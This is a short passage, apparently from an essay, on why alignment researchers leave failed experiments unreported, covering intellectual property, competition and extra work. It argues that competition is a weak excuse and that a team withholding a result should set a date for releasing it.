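Lee mentions intellectual property, competition and the extra work as obstacles to reporting failures. A company may not want rivals to learn which approaches to skip. Karl and colleagues cite an economic model in which sharing failures benefits both society and the competing researchers unless competition is too fierce, as in a race for a patent. Competition is a weak excuse for withholding failures in alignment research if the rivals' success would make everyone safer. A team that withholds a result for this reason should set a date for releasing it, because nobody may be able to write it up once the people who ran the experiment have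 moved on.
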